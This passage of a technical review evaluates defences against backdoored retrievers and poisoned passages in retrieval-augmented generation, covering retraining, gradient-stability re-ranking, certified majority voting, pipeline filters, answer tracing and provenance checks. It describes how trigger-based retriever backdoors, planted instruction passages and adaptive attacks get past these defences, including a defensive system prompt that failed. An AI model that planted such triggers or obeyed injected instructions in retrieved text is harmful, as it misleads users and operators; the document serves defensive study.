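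A developer who suspects that a retriever has a backdoor might retrain it on clean data. *Backdoor in the Loop* tested this with 27,500 clean training pairs for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data). It also tested setting the smallest 30% of eligible weights to zero before retraining, which might remove the backdoor if it depended on weights that normal retrieval barely uses. The table gives answer F1 for the backdoor that promotes irrelevant passages.

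| Repair | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |

After repair, scores on triggered questions were still 28.6 to 30.1 points lower than on clean questions for HotpotQA, and 23.1 to 24.1 points lower for TriviaQA. These are the best cases for the defender, because each row shows the training length that gave the highest score on triggered questions.

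This is probably because contrastive training barely changes a retriever on pairs it already matches well. A backdoored retriever matches most clean pairs well, and few clean questions contain the trigger.

A third repair, BPO, adds a backdoor that the defender controls and then trains it out, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. In one version, the defender's trigger retrieved its assigned document every time before the removal step and never afterward. But the attacker's trigger still lowered F1 by about 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 on TriviaQA. BPO was designed for image classifiers, and a better adaptation to retrieval might be more effective.

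The experiment shows that training can remove a retrieval backdoor when the defender knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it could try to reconstruct it and then train the retriever to return the right passages when it appears, but *Backdoor in the Loop* doesn't test this combination. Even a complete repair would leave any planted passages in the corpus, where the repaired retriever might still find them.

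### Re-ranking passages by how stable their match is

The next chance to catch poisoned passages is after retrieval, before they reach the generator. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) is based on the idea that a tuned passage often matches a question because of a few fragile features. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a related method, RAGMask, which hides the tokens that most influence a passage's similarity score and uses the resulting change to identify poisoned documents.

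ProGRank recalculates the similarity between a question and a passage about 20 times. Each time, it randomly drops some of the passage's tokens and some of the encoder's internal signals, then takes the gradient of the similarity with respect to a small set of weights. If the match comes from the passage as a whole, these gradients should be much the same. If it depends on a few tuned tokens, the gradient should change when they drop out. For gradients $g_1,\dots,g_R$, the consistency score is

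$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\big\lVert\frac1R\sum_r g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

Two identical gradients give a score of 1. Gradients of $(1,3)$ and $(1,0)$ have an average of length 1.80 and a root-mean-square length of 2.35, so the score is 0.77. The new ranking uses

$$\tilde s=s-w\,(P_{\text{rep}}+P_{\text{dr}}),\qquad w=\sigma(s-\mu)$$

where $P_{\text{rep}}=-\log\text{Rep}$ and $P_{\text{dr}}$ is a second penalty based on how far the gradients stray from their average in the worst runs. The threshold $\mu$ is near the top of the original scores, so that the penalties mainly affect passages that could reach the top-k.

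As published, the weight $w$ can't do this very well, because the scores are cosines and $s-\mu$ is usually small. A passage 0.2 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.55, and one 0.2 below gets 0.45. The second penalty can be larger than the whole difference in similarity between a perfect match and unrelated text, so stability can count for more than relevance. With the published settings, the penalty is about 0.27 when a passage's gradients stray by 10% and about 1.2 when they stray by 30%.

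The results are still impressive. The table shows averages over PoisonedRAG, LIAR and *Joint-GCG*. An attack counts as successful if the response contains the attacker's answer and not the correct one. GRADA is another re-ranking defence. In the adapted attacks, the attacker tried to evade ProGRank.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, GRADA | ASR, ProGRank | ASR, ProGRank with adapted attacks | Clean score, before and after ProGRank |
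|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88.2% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 44.0 / 30.4 (F1) |
| Natural Questions | 67.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 17.5 / 22.5 (exact match) |
| MS MARCO | 79.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 23.5 / 20.2 (ROUGE-L) |

Clean performance on HotpotQA drops substantially, as expected if stability sometimes outweighs relevance. ProGRank also takes 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for GRADA.

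The near-zero success rates may have been measured on very few questions. Several of the standard deviations listed for ProGRank are exactly what ten yes-or-no results would give, such as 0.483 for an accuracy of 0.3. Those for the undefended system match samples of up to about 100. An attack with a true success rate of 26% would fail on all ten questions about 5% of the time. The MS MARCO figure of 3.3% is also uncertain, because the rates listed for the three individual attacks average 0.4%.

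Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank on planted passages but not on a backdoored retriever, and they do not formally guarantee that all poisoned passages are unstable. With a backdoored retriever, ProGRank would measure stability using a model the attacker had trained. That training can teach the retriever to match a trigger with ordinary text across thousands of examples, so the match may well be stable.

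A variant that calculates the scores with a substitute retriever may be more promising. A substitute without the backdoor would give a low score to a passage unrelated to the question, such as an instruction or the cathedral article. The variant would be less useful against false passages on the right topic. It also couldn't restore genuine passages that the backdoored retriever had left out of the pool to be re-ranked.

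### Guarantees that need an honest majority

Some defences come with a proof of robustness. *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), an early example, describes RobustRAG, which has the generator answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This limits the effect of one bad passage but requires several generations per question.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the passages before generation. (Xue Tan's group is not the one that devised LIAR.) The system retrieves $K$ passages, forms every subset of $n$ passages, and represents each subset by joining its passages' vectors. It then looks for the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets, and passes a weighted average of that subset's passage vectors to the generator.

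The proof is short. Let $c$ be the centre without planted passages. Define $R$ so that a ball of radius $R$ around $c$ still contains more than half of the subsets after the attacker has replaced up to $\varepsilon$ passages. The new centre $c'$ has the smallest ball with this property, so its radius is at most $R$. Two majorities of the same collection must share at least one subset, and that subset is within $R$ of both centres. Hence

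$$d(c,c')\le 2R$$

In practice, the system finds the centre approximately, and the bound becomes $3\hat R$, where $\hat R$ is an estimate of the radius. Distances here are angles of at most 180 degrees, so the bound holds trivially once $\hat R$ reaches 60 degrees. The bound also limits only how far a vector moves, so the answer can still be wrong.

The method relies on subsets without planted passages being in the majority:

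$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

With ten retrieved passages, this allows four planted ones if $n=1$, two if $n=2$ and one if $n=3$. To tolerate the five planted passages that PoisonedRAG normally uses, the system would have to retrieve at least 11, 18 or 26 passages respectively. Tan and colleagues report that with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned on MS MARCO, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. They focus on false text and largely set aside planted instructions.

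They argue that a larger share of planted passages would be impractical for the attacker. That is reasonable when every planted passage has to outrank genuine ones in a clean retriever. With a backdoored retriever, the attacker only needs enough passages to fill the top $K$, and one trigger can retrieve them all. When planted passages fill the top $K$, the majority condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies.

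A retriever that promotes irrelevant but genuine passages is an even harder case for this approach. No passages are planted, so the majority condition is met and the guarantee technically holds. But the guarantee is relative to the same retriever's results on a clean corpus, and those results are already useless.

*ReliabilityRAG* proposes using document ranking as a sign of reliability. This makes sense for web search, where search companies have worked for decades to resist manipulation. But if the ranking comes from a backdoored retriever, the attacker controls the top positions.

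### Defending the whole pipeline

Dai and colleagues tested DisarmRAG against defences at several points in the pipeline, so their results come closest to a test against a joint attack. Self-RAG has the language model reflect on the retrieved passages and its own answer. InstructRAG teaches the model to explain which retrieved material is useful and ignore the rest. TrustRAG, by Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, clusters the retrieved passages to find suspicious groups, then uses the model's own knowledge to filter what remains.

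The other defences in the table are simpler. One rewords the question before retrieval. Another combines the dense retriever with BM25, which matches words, and a third removes passages whose wording is statistically unusual.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| Self-RAG | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% |
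| TrustRAG, after the attacker adapted | 75% | 62% | 78% |
| Reworded question | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Dense retrieval with BM25 | 90% | – | – |
| Filter for unusual text | 89% | – | – |

TrustRAG was much more effective at first. It held the average attack success rate of the original instruction passage to 21.83%, close to the 18% for PoisonedRAG, which uses false passages alone. Dai and colleagues then revised the instruction with TrustRAG in mind, and the rate rose to 71.67%. The lower rate applies to an attacker who hasn't anticipated the defence, but TrustRAG is public, so a careful attacker could test against it in advance.

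Self-RAG made little difference, perhaps because the same model both reads the instruction and judges the passages. A system prompt telling the generator to ignore commands in retrieved text did no better, with attack success rates of 90–94% on four models.

The BM25 result depends on how the system weights the dense and BM25 scores. Dai and colleagues gave the dense score 70% of the weight. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and the instruction gets 1 from the backdoored retriever and 0 from BM25, for a total of 0.7. A genuine passage with a perfect BM25 score would need a dense score above 0.57 to beat it. With equal weights, any dense score above 0 would be enough. They don't report results for other weights, so a more balanced combination might work against the instruction. Word matching wouldn't stop the false passages, though, because they contain the question's words.

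The best defence against the instruction may be to re-rank passages with a cross-encoder, a second model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. But Dai and colleagues consider cross-encoders another weak point, because an attacker could edit them too. In their test on 50 questions, editing the cross-encoder raised its average score for the instruction from 0.000 to 0.999 and changed its scores for other question-passage pairs by less than 0.005.

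The starting value is more useful to a defender, because it shows that an unaltered cross-encoder gave the instruction a score of almost zero and would probably have put it at the bottom of the list. The attacker would have to get a second altered model installed, and ideally the developer would have chosen the two models independently. Dai and colleagues did not test the whole pipeline with a cross-encoder, altered or unaltered. An unaltered one would still leave plausible false passages near the top for the generator to handle.

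### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When prevention fails, the operator can try to find the text that caused the wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a method that looks for the responsible words within a passage. During normal use, it records each question, the answer and the exact retrieved text that went into the prompt.

If a user or monitor reports a bad answer, the method returns to that record. It selects suspicious pieces of text, hides them one at a time, and runs the generator again with everything else unchanged. If hiding a piece makes the bad answer disappear, that piece was probably a cause. This requires no access to the generator's weights. Cui and Liu tested the method with five kinds of poisoning attack and six language models, and it gave the best overall balance between finding the planted text and not wrongly flagging the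 text around it.

Attacks with several planted passages are harder to trace. If four false passages support the same answer, hiding any one leaves three, and the answer may not change. The operator would have to hide passages in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of passages. The instruction planted by DisarmRAG contains no false claim, so an operator searching for the source of a false answer could find the claim and leave the instruction in the corpus.

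Cui and Liu exclude attacks that alter the retriever or generator. Removing a passage leaves such a backdoor in place, and it can still return other planted passages or ones the attacker adds later. BadRDM's altered retriever, for example, kept most of its effect even with a clean image database. In the cathedral attack, the traced document would be an accurate encyclopedia article. Deleting it would damage the corpus, and the trigger would probably retrieve the nearest remaining document instead.

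The same logs could help check the retriever. An operator could rerun the question on the same corpus with an independent retriever. If the suspect passage originally ranked first but now ranks far lower, the original retriever is worth investigating. Retrievers without backdoors also disagree, so one mismatch would be weak evidence, but repeated mismatches on questions that share a word would be stronger evidence.

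### From a ranking to a decision

Detectors and tracing methods often produce a list ranked by suspicion, but the operator still has to choose a cutoff. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (October 2026) found that a method can rank suspicious passages well without providing a usable threshold.

When few questions contain the trigger, most of the questions a detector flags can be clean. For its supplementary measures, *Backdoor in the Loop* sets the threshold of its question detectors so that 5% of clean questions exceed it. The MuSiQue test had 970 clean questions, so about 49 would raise false alarms. Even a detector that caught all 30 triggered questions would be wrong about most of the questions it flagged. In TriviaQA, only 0.8% of questions contained the trigger word, so at best about one alarm in seven would be correct. If the trigger were a rare token that only the attacker uses, false alarms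 could outnumber correct ones by thousands to one.

Setting the threshold is also a problem. The researchers set it at the score that 5% of clean questions exceed, which required knowing which questions were clean, and they used the same questions for the evaluation. An operator could set the threshold on trusted data, but scores may shift when users ask about new subjects. The operator also has no examples of the unknown attack, so they can't estimate how many triggered questions the threshold would miss.

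Re-ranking avoids an explicit threshold because the system always passes the best $k$ passages to the generator. But a re-ranker demotes unstable passages even when no one has planted a malicious passage, which may partly explain why ProGRank lowered clean scores on HotpotQA.

Ranking passages by their likely blame for an incident always puts one first, even when no passage is to blame. Cui and Liu allow for wrong answers caused by the generator's own errors, and replaying the query can help distinguish these from errors caused by a passage. If hiding every retrieved passage doesn't change the answer, the corpus probably didn't cause it.

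### Checking where models and passages came from

Because repair is unreliable, a retriever's origin is especially important. Most published retriever backdoors depend on a developer installing a checkpoint from an untrustworthy source. Developers who use the original publisher's file and verify its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, would block an attacker who republishes an edited copy.

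Developers have reasons to use copies anyway. Dai and colleagues list third-party variants of the bge-m3 encoder for Korean and for Spanish law, three of which had more than 75,000 downloads each. Developers can use a hash to check that such a file arrived intact, but not that whoever trained it was honest. Benchmarks offer limited reassurance. In PoisonGPT, a demonstration that Dai and colleagues cite, an edited language model lost less than 0.1% accuracy on standard tests.

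Checking a model's checkpoints also fails to detect poisoned training data. In Clop and Teglia's topic backdoor, the developer fine-tunes a clean retriever on poisoned pairs, so the model's file history would show no tampering. The developer would also have to check where the training pairs came from.

A record of who added each passage to the corpus, and when, would let an operator review new material and remove everything from a bad source at once. It would make TrojanRAG and DisarmRAG harder to carry out, since both need planted text. It would not stop attacks that use a compromised retriever with genuine documents, and operators of a public encyclopedia or web index can't vet every contributor.

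The argument for provenance checks is based on what the attacks require. None of the defence experiments described here measures how many attacks the checks would prevent, or how often developers would skip them to get a model that works better in their language.
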